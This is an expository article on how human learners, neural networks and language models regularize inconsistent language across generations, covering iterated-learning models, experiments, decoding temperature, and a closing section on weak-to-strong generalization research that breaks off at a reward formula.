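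The fixed-step rule does not easily explain adults who match. Under the formula, a learner matches exactly only when the scale has a single step, and therefore repeats whichever form it heard last. But the adults in Ferdinand's experiment could report how common each form had been across many examples. The rule also uses one number for both what a learner knows and what it says, so it can't explain why six-year-olds overused one classifier when they spoke but showed no preference when someone offered them both.

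## How can a weak preference for consistency change a language over generations?

In iterated learning, each person learns a language from examples, then produces the examples that the next person learns from. A learner who copies an inconsistent language almost exactly still passes on a slightly altered version. These small changes can build up, so adults who hardly regularize on their own might still make a language regular together. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) worked out how this could happen and then tested it on chains of people.

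### A learner who seems only to match

Their model has two competing forms, A and B. A learner hears n sentences, k of them with A, and has to estimate r, the rate at which the language uses A. The learner starts with expectations about r, which the model represents as a Beta(a, a) distribution. Its density is proportional to

rᵃ⁻¹ (1 − r)ᵃ⁻¹

If a is 1, the learner considers every rate equally likely. If a is greater than 1, the learner expects A and B to be about equally common. If a is less than 1, the learner expects one form to dominate, but has no view about which. With a = 0.1, for example, the learner sees about a 75% chance that one form accounts for more than 95% of uses.

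After hearing the sentences, the learner updates these expectations by Bayes' rule. The average estimate of r is then

(k + a) / (n + 2a)

Suppose a learner with a = 0.1, who expects consistency, hears A in 6 sentences out of 10. The learner would estimate A's frequency as 6.1/10.2, or 0.598, so anyone testing them would conclude that they match the proportion they heard. A learner with a = 5, who expects an even mixture, would estimate 0.55. Telling these two learners apart would take a great many test sentences, although their expectations are opposite.

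The difference becomes obvious over generations. In the version of the model that best fitted people's behavior, each learner picks a rate at random, in proportion to its probability in the updated distribution, and uses A at that rate. Reali and Griffiths draw on an earlier proof that, in a long chain of such learners, the rates come to follow the distribution every learner started with, whatever the first one heard. The table shows results for many chains that begin with 6 A's in 10, where a = 0.1 and each learner hears ten sentences from the one before.

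| Position in the chain | Chance that two sentences from this speaker use different forms | Average use of A across chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 44% | 60% |
| 5th | 22% | 59% |
| 10th | 12% | 58% |
| 20th | 9% | 57% |
| Long run | 8% | 50% |

Individual speakers become far more consistent, but the average use of A does not rise, because some chains settle on A and others on B. If a were 5, the chance of hearing different forms would stay above 45% indefinitely.

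If learners always speak at their average estimate, instead of picking a rate at random, their chains don't settle into exactly the same distribution, but they still end up mostly near 0 or 100% if a is small enough (below 0.56, with ten sentences per generation). In a related debate about learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, Dediu (2009) found that these learners behave much like those who pick at random when the population has more than one teacher and one learner.

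### Chains of people

Reali and Griffiths first tested 30 students individually. Each student saw six objects ten times each. Each time, the object appeared with one of two made-up names, and the ratio between the names ranged from 0:10 to 5:5 across objects. The student then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, students chose the names about as often as they had seen them. For instance, names they had seen three, four and five times were chosen 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times.

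Another 50 students did the same task in ten chains of five, with each person's choices determining what the next person saw. By the fourth generation, everyone used a single name for each object. The best-fitting value of a for these choices was 0.026, which corresponds to a strong expectation that each object has one name, but ten examples can easily outweigh it.

The chains became regular faster than this model predicts. With a = 0.026, a learner who has heard two names five times each has only about a 2% chance of using just one of them. But 6 of the 30 students in the first experiment used a single name for every object, and so did 22 of the 64 adults whom Ferdinand and colleagues later tested on a very similar task. One such person can make a whole chain regular, since every later learner hears only one name per object. If one person in five regularizes this strongly, there is a 59%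 chance of at least one among the first four learners. So a minority of strong regularizers may be responsible for much of the effect, and the group averages in the first experiment would have hidden them.

How much people regularize in one generation also poorly predicts where a chain of learners will end up. Ferdinand and colleagues used their results with words and marbles to calculate what would happen if endless generations responded the same way.

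| Task | Entropy after one learner | Entropy in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.66 bits | 0.61 bits |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.50 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Words, one object | 0.48 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Words, six objects | 0.32 bits | 0.24 bits |

People who tracked six containers of marbles removed about as much variation as people who learned names for one object. In the long run, however, the names become much more regular, because people who had heard only one name rarely went back to using two.

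### Regularity by chance

A language can lose a form even if nobody prefers consistency. Suppose a speaker uses form B 20% of the time and the next learner hears ten sentences. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them contains B, and a learner who copies faithfully will then never use it. Linguists call this drift, a term from genetics. Schumacher and Pierrehumbert (2021), in *Familiarity, consistency, and systematizing in morphology*, explain that chains of unbiased learners eventually settle on a single form, and that each form's chance of being the one that remains is proportional to its initial frequency.

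Drift is hard to distinguish from a weak bias because the mathematics is so similar. Reali and Griffiths showed that learners who use each form at their average estimate of its frequency follow the same equations as the Wright-Fisher model, which geneticists use to describe how gene variants spread or vanish by chance. In *Words as alleles* (2010), they used such a model to reproduce the S-shaped curve that language changes often follow, without giving either form an advantage.

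The two explanations differ in how fast variation should disappear. If people only matched, with ten choices per object, each generation would reduce variation (the chance that two choices differ) by 10% on average. An object whose names started at 5:5 would keep about two thirds of its variation after four learners (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), but in the experiment it kept none.

Reali and Griffiths also ran a control in which drift was equally possible. Another 50 people, again in ten chains of five, watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten. The experimenter secretly switched to two-headed or two-tailed coins so that the first person in each chain saw a 9:1 split. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved toward an even split. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails and later participants also made extreme predictions. So passing behavior along a chain doesn't automatically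 make it regular. But the control doesn't show that the preference is specific to words, because people expect coins to be fair and the participants had only one coin to track.

Historical records are harder to interpret because nobody can rerun history. In *Evolutionary forces in language change*, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) tested whether drift alone could explain changes in 36 American English verbs between 1810 and 2009. They rejected that explanation for six verbs, of which two were moving toward "-ed" ("weaved" and "smelled") and four toward irregular forms ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck"). Speakers who settle on "snuck" use that verb more consistently, but they also make it less like other verbs.

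With 36 tests at the 5% level, about two should reach significance by chance, so some of the six may be false alarms. Failing to reject drift for the other 30 verbs doesn't show that they drifted. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) reanalyzes the same verbs with a method that proved more reliable. Ahern and colleagues also found signs that rarer verbs drift more, as one would expect if learners hear fewer examples of them.

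### Keeping both forms

A language passed along a chain of learners can become predictable without losing any of its forms. Smith and Wonnacott (2010), in *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning*, taught 50 students, in ten chains of five, to describe moving animals in sentences such as *glim cow fip* ("cows move"). The first student in each chain saw one plural marker, *fip* or *tay*, 75% of the time and the other 25%, in the same proportions for each of four nouns. Each student then typed four plurals per noun, which were used to teach the next student.

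The average use of the initially dominant marker did not change significantly over the five generations. But in nine of the ten chains, the last student's language was perfectly predictable, and six of those nine still had both markers. A typical final language used *fip* with cows and pigs and *tay* with rabbits and giraffes.

In Reali and Griffiths's experiment, too, each object ended up with one name. But each object had its own pair of names, so when learners settled on one, the other dropped out of the language. Smith and Wonnacott's nouns all shared the same two markers, so both markers could survive.

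Smith and Wonnacott tested whether the pairing of nouns and markers could be accidental by shuffling each student's markers among the nouns 100,000 times. Only three of the ten first learners had paired them more systematically than chance would explain, compared with six of the seven final learners who still used both markers. This test doesn't rule out drift, because if the rates for different nouns had diverged by chance, a later student who faithfully matched them would also pass.

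Drift is an unlikely explanation. If each learner had only matched the marker rates for each noun, producing four plurals per noun, all four nouns would have had a fixed marker after five generations in about 39% of chains. The probability of this happening in at least nine of ten chains is about 1 in 800. The first learners also reduced conditional entropy by 0.42 bits on average, whereas matching would have reduced it by only 0.22. Smith and Wonnacott got the same result in a second experiment with eight chains, where each learner produced 12 plurals per noun to reduce the influence of chance.

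These students were adults, so the finding weakens the argument that children must have done most of the regularizing in creoles. Weak preferences in adults might be enough to regularize a language over several generations. Reali and Griffiths point out that this would fit evidence that creoles developed more gradually than linguists once thought. Such gradual change doesn't explain a child like Simon, who outperformed his parents in a single generation.

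### When many speakers hide a preference

In these chains each person has one teacher, but real learners hear many people. Suppose one speaker always says *cow fip* and *pig tay*, and another always says *cow tay* and *pig fip*. Each speaker is consistent, but a learner who hears them equally often and doesn't keep track of who said what hears each noun with each marker half the time.

Smith and colleagues simulated this with learners like those in Reali and Griffiths's model. They compared chains that had one speaker per generation with chains that had two, five or ten, whose sentences all went into a common pool. All the chains lost variation over five generations, but those with more speakers lost it more slowly. With ten speakers, the original proportions were still largely intact. The individual deviations cancel out, so a very large community's rate would just follow the learners' average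 estimate, which was 59.8% in the earlier example, even if every member expected the language to be consistent. (The simulations used a = 0.26, a value that Smith and colleagues attribute to Reali and Griffiths, whose own estimate was a tenth of that. Stronger preferences gave similar results.)

They then ran the experiment with 150 adults, in ten chains with one person per generation and ten with two. The choice of marker became predictable from the noun more slowly in the two-person chains (p = .027). In half of the two-person chains, a picture showed which of two aliens had said each sentence, and participants later spoke for one of them. The model predicted that learners who copied only their own alien would develop consistent habits as fast as people in one-person chains. Showing the aliens made no difference, so participants apparently pooled what both had said.

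Smith and colleagues conclude that even very strong individual biases can be invisible in a community's language. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, since the two-person chains still became more predictable, but more slowly. Biases also cancel out only when learners deviate in different directions. When most learners favor the same form, as the five- and six-year-olds did in Austin's 67/33 language, pooling their speech preserves the change.

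Conversation may also counteract the mixing. Smith and colleagues review experiments in which pairs of adults learned a variable language and then used it to communicate. The partners copied each other's choices and tended to converge on a system without unpredictable variation. People also became more consistent when their partner was secretly a computer that kept using both forms at the original rates, but none of them became fully consistent. Speakers who vary adapt more readily to a partner who always uses one form than consistent speakers adapt to a partner who varies. Once some people in a community are fully consistent, conversation should therefore draw the rest toward them.

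### Which form wins?

How a language changes depends on how its learners depart from what they hear. Under pure drift, a form that starts at 60% takes over in 60% of chains and disappears in the other 40%. Chains of learners with a symmetric Beta prior behave similarly at first, but the form's initial advantage slowly fades, and eventually both forms are equally likely to dominate.

When learners exaggerate whichever form is dominant, the first teacher's habits have much more influence on later generations. In a chain of Mandelshtam and Komarova's fixed-step learners, each learner has eight steps and teaches the next at its long-run rate. A form that starts at 60% rises to 78%, then 95%, then 99%. A form that starts at 40% almost vanishes over the same three generations, even if it is the correct one.

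A preference for a particular form can completely override how often each form was used at the start. Schumacher and Pierrehumbert taught English-speaking adults a mixture of ordinary plural marking and a rarer system that marks single items instead. In the versions built around the rarer system, some people made the familiar plural pattern more regular, some made the rarer one more regular, and others roughly matched the input. If most learners preferred the familiar pattern, that preference would favor it over generations, whether or not the first teacher had meant to teach it.

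None of these models includes what the first teacher intended, so a chain is just as likely to end in A whether A was the intended form or the mistake. Later learners are even less able to discover the mistake, because once a chain has dropped the intended form, they no longer hear it.

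## Do neural networks regularize inconsistent language?

Researchers have given neural networks several of the tasks that people did in these experiments. Networks learn through training, which adjusts their weights, the numbers that determine their output. A language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, can also learn a pattern from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. This second kind of learning leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't last beyond the conversation. Results from one kind of learning may not hold for the other.

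### Schuler's task in a prompt

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave the nine-noun plural task that Schuler and colleagues had used with children and adults to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and the reasoning model o3-mini (2025). Each model read 13 short paragraphs containing 23 singulars and 49 plurals, then filled in the plurals of six new nouns, twice each. A learner who follows the Tolerance Principle should extend the plural marker *ka* to new nouns when four of the nine nouns are exceptions, but not when six are.

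| | 5 regular nouns, 4 exceptions | 3 regular nouns, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals with *ka* in the text | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| *Ka* on new nouns: o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| *Ka* on new nouns: GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| *Ka* on new nouns: adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| *Ka* on new nouns: children | 91.7% | 16.9% |

On average, o3-mini resembled the adults and came even closer to the rates in the text. But some runs used *ka* every time and others rarely or never, and the adults were split in a similar way. Ma and Xu call this probability matching, but a run that always uses *ka* isn't matching the rates in the text. As with the children who learned Sillyspeak, individual habits were more extreme than the average.

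GPT-4o resembled the children only in how sharply its use of *ka* fell when there were more exceptions. With four exceptions, nearly all the children always used *ka*, but GPT-4o didn't do so in any run. When Ma and Xu asked the models afterwards what pattern they had noticed, o3-mini identified *ka* as the regular marker in 10 of 15 runs with four exceptions and 7 of 15 with six, while GPT-4o never did.

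The 15 runs per version are also weaker evidence than results from 15 people would be. There were five runs for each of three paragraph orders, and Ma and Xu set GPT-4o to give its most likely answer every time, so runs with the same order should be nearly identical. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones.

### How decoding can turn matching into maximizing

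A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate decoding rule then picks one. Most decoding rules have a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p before the draw:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities. Lower temperatures make it choose the more likely tokens more often. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely one (Foster 2026, *Do Language Models Mix?*). The table shows how often a model would produce a form if a single token decided between that form and one alternative.

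| Temperature | Model assigns 40% | Model assigns 60% | Model assigns 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 63% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A model that has learned a 60/40 mixture exactly will therefore look like a perfect matcher at temperature 1 and a perfect maximizer at temperature 0, although it has learned the same thing in both cases. If the 60% form is correct, temperature 0 makes the model's output more accurate than its teacher's. If the 40% form is correct, it disappears from the model's output. Researchers can often read the learned probabilities directly from a network, which they can't do with a child.

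This affects how to interpret GPT-4o's results, since Ma and Xu ran it at temperature 0. Its 41.7% means that *ka* was its most likely answer for about 5 of the 12 blanks, not that it gave *ka* a probability of 41.7%. If it had given *ka* a probability of 60% for every new noun, it would have used *ka* in every blank on every run. Its preference must therefore have varied from blank to blank.

### Models that are told the odds

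Models can maximize for reasons other than low temperature. Foster asked six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time. The models made each choice in a new conversation, at temperature 1 wherever the provider allowed it. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found a similar pattern in earlier models, whose answers switched almost completely from one option to the other as the requested probability rose.

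Reasoning made the choices more uniform. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weights model, chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 replies when it answered immediately, but in only 46 when it reasoned first. Randomness in the wording of the reasoning doesn't make the choices vary if nearly every version reaches the same conclusion. When Foster gave the models a random-number generator, all six came close to the requested rates, so they could follow the instruction but could not produce the randomness themselves.

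The prompt stated the probabilities, so these models didn't have to learn them. The results show that a current model can maximize even when it has been given the rates. They don't show what it would do if it had to infer the rates of an inconsistent language from examples. In that case, it might also look for a hidden rule, as many adults do.

### Networks trained on inconsistent languages

Small networks trained on an inconsistent language mostly reproduce its inconsistency. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, set up chains of networks that described routes on a grid, such as "up 2, left 3, down 1". A marker before each phrase could show its place in the sequence. In one language, half of the sentences had a fixed phrase order and half a free order, and each marker was missing 10% of the time. Lian and colleagues expected later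 generations either to drop the markers or to use them more consistently. Instead, accuracy fell rapidly, most sentences stopped fitting any recognizable type, and the language became unintelligible without becoming regular.

The networks largely preserved a milder kind of inconsistency, in which each sentence followed one of three consistent patterns chosen at random. The proportions of the three patterns stayed fairly stable for 20 generations, and halving the number of examples each network learned from made little difference. In Smith and Wonnacott's human chains, a small tendency to depart from matching accumulated until the language became regular, but these networks had no such tendency. They also produced sentences for the next generation by sampling from their own probabilities, so they passed on some unlikely sentences, including mistakes.

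*Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) reports that communication changed how networks used inconsistent language. The networks were first trained on examples alone, from languages in which a marker followed two thirds of objects. After this training, they used the marker and the possible word orders at about the same rates as the input. In these tests each network always gave its most likely sentence, so it would describe the same scene the same way every time. The networks matched the overall rates by marking objects in some scenes and not others, which is more consistent than the averages suggest.

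The researchers then rewarded pairs of networks when the listener worked out what the speaker meant. When word order already showed who did what to whom, 17 of the 20 pairs shortened their sentences, mainly by dropping markers. In a language where subject-first and object-first orders were equally common, 14 pairs came to favor object-first and two favored subject-first, so these pairs became more consistent without a majority order to follow. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) again found that networks roughly matched their input after learning alone. The networks used markers selectively only after communicating, when their use depended on whether a noun could be both subject and object.

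A pretrained language model also moved toward matching as training continued. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on strings that ended in A or B. Each string began with one of 110 invented words, followed by X or Y, and each invented word had its own rate of A. Kapatsinski read the model's probabilities directly, so decoding did not affect the results. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 predicted A at the average rate for all words followed by the same letter, X or Y. By the 20th pass, it relied mostly on each word's own rate, but its predictions for rare words still leaned toward that average.

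This leaning differs from regularization. If a rare word had appeared twice, both times with A, the model would still predict some B's after it because similar words took B. That is often sensible, since two examples are weak evidence of the true rate. GPT-2's estimates were closest to the true rates after 11 passes, and further training made them worse by fitting chance fluctuations in the sample.

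### Rules with exceptions

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested whether a network would show the sudden threshold that Shi and Emond reported in infants. They trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a small language model, from scratch. In one experiment, the rule swapped two words in a three-word sentence, as in the infant study. In another, strings of 16 digits began with 1 if they followed the rule and with 0 if they were exceptions.

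BabyBERTa's accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant drop at the predicted limit. It also needed thousands of sentences to learn the word-swap rule, which infants had learned from 16 or fewer. Repeating the same sentences helped a great deal, although under the Tolerance Principle only the number of different items should matter.

The scoring may make BabyBERTa seem more tolerant of exceptions than it is. Friedman and colleagues counted an answer as correct whenever the model gave the rule-following string a higher probability than the alternative. As with temperature 0, a slight preference scored the same as certainty, so a high score with many exceptions doesn't mean that the model treated the rule as general. But accuracy fell gradually, which suggests that the model's preference varied between strings of digits. A model with the same preference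 for every string would have scored 100% until exceptions reached half of the strings.

### Smaller networks and the memory account

According to the "less is more" idea, children regularize because they remember less. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) found something that looks similar in neural networks. Pairs of networks had to invent a shared language. A sender received a meaning, such as who loves whom, and described it in up to six letters, and a receiver had to reconstruct the meaning from those letters. Conklin varied the size of the networks' hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, and trained 20 pairs of each size. The variation score below runs from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a random one.

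| Units in each hidden layer | Variation in the language | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of combination |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 500 | 0.56 | 82% |
| 800 | 0.69 | 81% |

Smaller networks developed more regular languages, as Conklin had predicted from research on human memory. But regularity did not improve accuracy, and even the smallest networks' languages were far from regular.

The experiment supports the memory account only by analogy, because the networks never received inconsistent input and so had nothing to regularize. The size of a hidden layer also limits both learning and production, whereas the memory-load experiments with people were able to separate the two. A more direct test would train networks of different sizes on the same 60/40 language and compare the probabilities they learned.

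### Chains of language models

Larger language models become more regular when they learn from one another's output. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 2023 models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations. Each generation started from the same original model and trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. Across 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms in Llama's output rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The share of regular forms in text written by people was 61%, so the models became more regular by moving away from correct English.

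*On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology* (2018) reports a similar result for earlier chains of much smaller networks, which regularized infrequent irregular verbs but could keep frequent ones. The networks learned the general pattern long before they mastered individual exceptions. Learning one verb also helped them learn related ones, as "went" did for the rarer "underwent".

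Decoding could account for some of the change in Guo's chains, because the models generated text at a temperature of 0.8. Suppose every model perfectly matches the text it learns from, and a form starts with a 60% share. At this temperature, its share rises to 62% after one generation and 98% after ten. Guo and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which would eventually remove the rarer form. But neither setting easily explains *wringed*, because both favor the form that is already more common, which for this verb was presumably "wrung". That change suggests that the models themselves were biased toward the regular pattern.

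Other simulations show that chains of networks magnify the biases of individual networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, words such as "some" and "all". Single networks learn some kinds of quantifier more easily than others, and over 300 generations this bias can shape the whole language. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites similar evidence that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in large language models.

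Guo and colleagues slowed the change by selecting the passages each generation learned from. They had a larger model score each passage on whether it was coherent, how well it could be summarized and whether a reader could answer questions about it, then kept the best 70%. After ten generations, the share of regular verb forms was 71%, compared with 87% without selection and 61% in human writing.

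## How far do strong AI models surpass the weak models that train them?

In Guo's chains, every model learned from another copy of the same model. But a model that learns from a weaker one may already know more about the task than its teacher does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the standard experiment on this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They wanted to prepare for a time when people have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check, such as a million lines of complicated code. The researchers had no such system, so they used a small model in place of the person and a larger model in place of the system.

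### A small model teaches a large one

The researchers split a dataset in half and trained a small model, the weak teacher, on the correct labels for the first half. The teacher then labeled the second half, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, trained on those labels, and the researchers scored it against the correct answers. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had already learned to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

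Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. PGR is 0 for a student that copies its teacher, mistakes included, and negative for a student that does worse than its teacher.

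A higher PGR doesn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. In a side experiment, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classified 56.6% of pictures correctly and taught two newer networks. One reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as much, reaching 64.2%, but its PGR was only 42% because its ceiling was 74.9%.

### Results by task

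| Task | What the student had to decide | PGR with ordinary training | With larger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Which of two labels is right, e.g. whether an answer to a science question is correct | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Falls |
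| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Changes little |

Students outscored their teachers in almost every combination of task and model size. But they recovered the least in reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots on people's ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly for models more capable than the people rating them.

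Outperforming the teacher was an easy standard to meet in chess, because the models' pretraining data included records of chess games and the models could solve some puzzles without further training. After learning from a very weak teacher, some large students did worse than the same model with no teaching.

Chess results improved when training went in smaller steps, with the smallest model teaching a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on up to the largest. This method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it any ratings, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points.

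### Rewarding the student for confidence

Ordinary training pulls the student toward the teacher's label even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. In effect, the student trains on a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

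Suppose the teacher gives a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student gives 80%. Ordinary training would push the student down toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, where the 1 is the student's 80% rounded up. The student therefore becomes slightly more confident that the answer is correct. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the teacher. The cutoff for rounding moves so that half of each batch rounds up, because half of the labels in these datasets were positive.

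The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest teacher trained the largest student. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. The rounding turns a student's mild preference into a firm one, as decoding at temperature 0 does, so it helps only if the student's preferences are mostly right.

### How many mistakes does the student copy?

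With unlimited data, ordinary training should make the student copy all its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this even with limited data. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

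Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the two must have shared some mistakes. In the earlier example, a student scores 75% after learning from a teacher that scores 60%, on a task with two possible answers. If the student agrees with the teacher on 90% of the questions the teacher gets right, it must also repeat 47.5% of the teacher's mistakes, and the two agree on 73% of all questions. On such a task, agreement falls below the student's accuracy only when the student repeats fewer than half of the teacher's mistakes. With the confidence loss, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a few of the settings where the loss worked best.

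Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Burns and colleagues constructed teacher mistakes to find out which ones students copy. They used a pretrained model to turn each question in a science dataset into a list of numerical features. The teacher was a simple classifier that used only some of these features. The student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly.

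- When the student learned from this teacher, it hardly improved on it.
- When the labels were correct except for the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When the labels came from a teacher with 300 features and also contained random errors, the student recovered roughly the accuracy that this teacher had without the random errors.

In the third case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. The type of error mattered even when the number of errors stayed the same. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions than when they were a small model's natural mistakes.

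### Replications and attempts at improvement

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to teach Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets that had room for improvement. Most of the group's attempts to raise PGR further failed, including one that discarded labels that conflicted with patterns in the student's internal activity.

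The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = .135). Chance alone would produce 16 or more wins only about once in 75 tries, so the confidence loss probably did much worse than ordinary training on some of the other five datasets. EleutherAI also notes that Burns and colleagues found little benefit from this loss at these model sizes.

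The confidence loss works much better on some datasets than on others. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that, with GPT-2 as the teacher, the confidence loss gave a PGR of 61% on science questions but −11% on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Ordinary training had a positive PGR on both, so on the second dataset the student surpassed its teacher with ordinary training but fell short of it with the confidence loss. The paper's selective method, which uses a classifier to predict which questions the student can already answer, raised the PGRs to 65% and 15%.

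Researchers can also try to improve a student by having it relabel the data, then training a fresh copy of it on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain in EleutherAI's experiments. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, found that it made students worse. Their original students outscored their teachers on average across eight skills, from arithmetic to planning, but missed some questions that the teachers got right. Training on the students' labels made the new students more confident in such mistakes. Mixing the teachers' labels back in helped, but not enough to match training on the teachers' labels alone.

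In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (August 2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues examined a related approach called label refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak teacher's labeled examples in its prompt and then writes new labels. In their theoretical analysis, neither refinement nor ordinary training on weak labels reaches the target, however much data there is. An idealized method could, but it would be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' solutions, and refinement worked less well than training on a capable model's solutions.

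### Filtering out the teacher's mistakes

A more successful approach is to discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate, with around 60% correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to use the teacher's internal activity to predict whether each label was right, then trained students on the labels with the highest predicted reliability.

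| Task | Teacher and its score | Student | Untrained | Random sample of teacher's labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
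| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B, 28.5% | OLMo2-13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels worked about as well as correct ones in the first three rows, better in the fourth and much worse in the fifth. The students in the fourth row were trained on few mistakes, because about 95% of the trusted chess labels were correct even though the teacher solved only 6.9% of puzzles overall. Most of the trusted labels' advantage over correct ones came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student still scored 43.6%.

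The second row shows why PGR can mislead when the student already knows the task. OLMo2-13B scored 31 points above its teacher before training on any of the teacher's labels, and training on a random sample of them added only 0.9 points. The 2023 formula gives a PGR of 83%, but it was already 81% before this training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score, which gives 12%. Their "recovery" figures are therefore not comparable with PGR.

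The method also needs some correct labels to train the filter. These can come from a different dataset, but the filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Learning from how the teacher changed

Several studies from 2026 involve models that write long solutions to mathematics problems. A common technique, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own solution and adjusts the student's probabilities at each step toward the teacher's. This can make the student worse if it is better than the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, dropped to about 50% after imitating a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%.

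The teacher had itself improved from 28.5% through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the student on the change in the teacher:

reward for a step = log(teacher's probability after reinforcement learning / its probability before)

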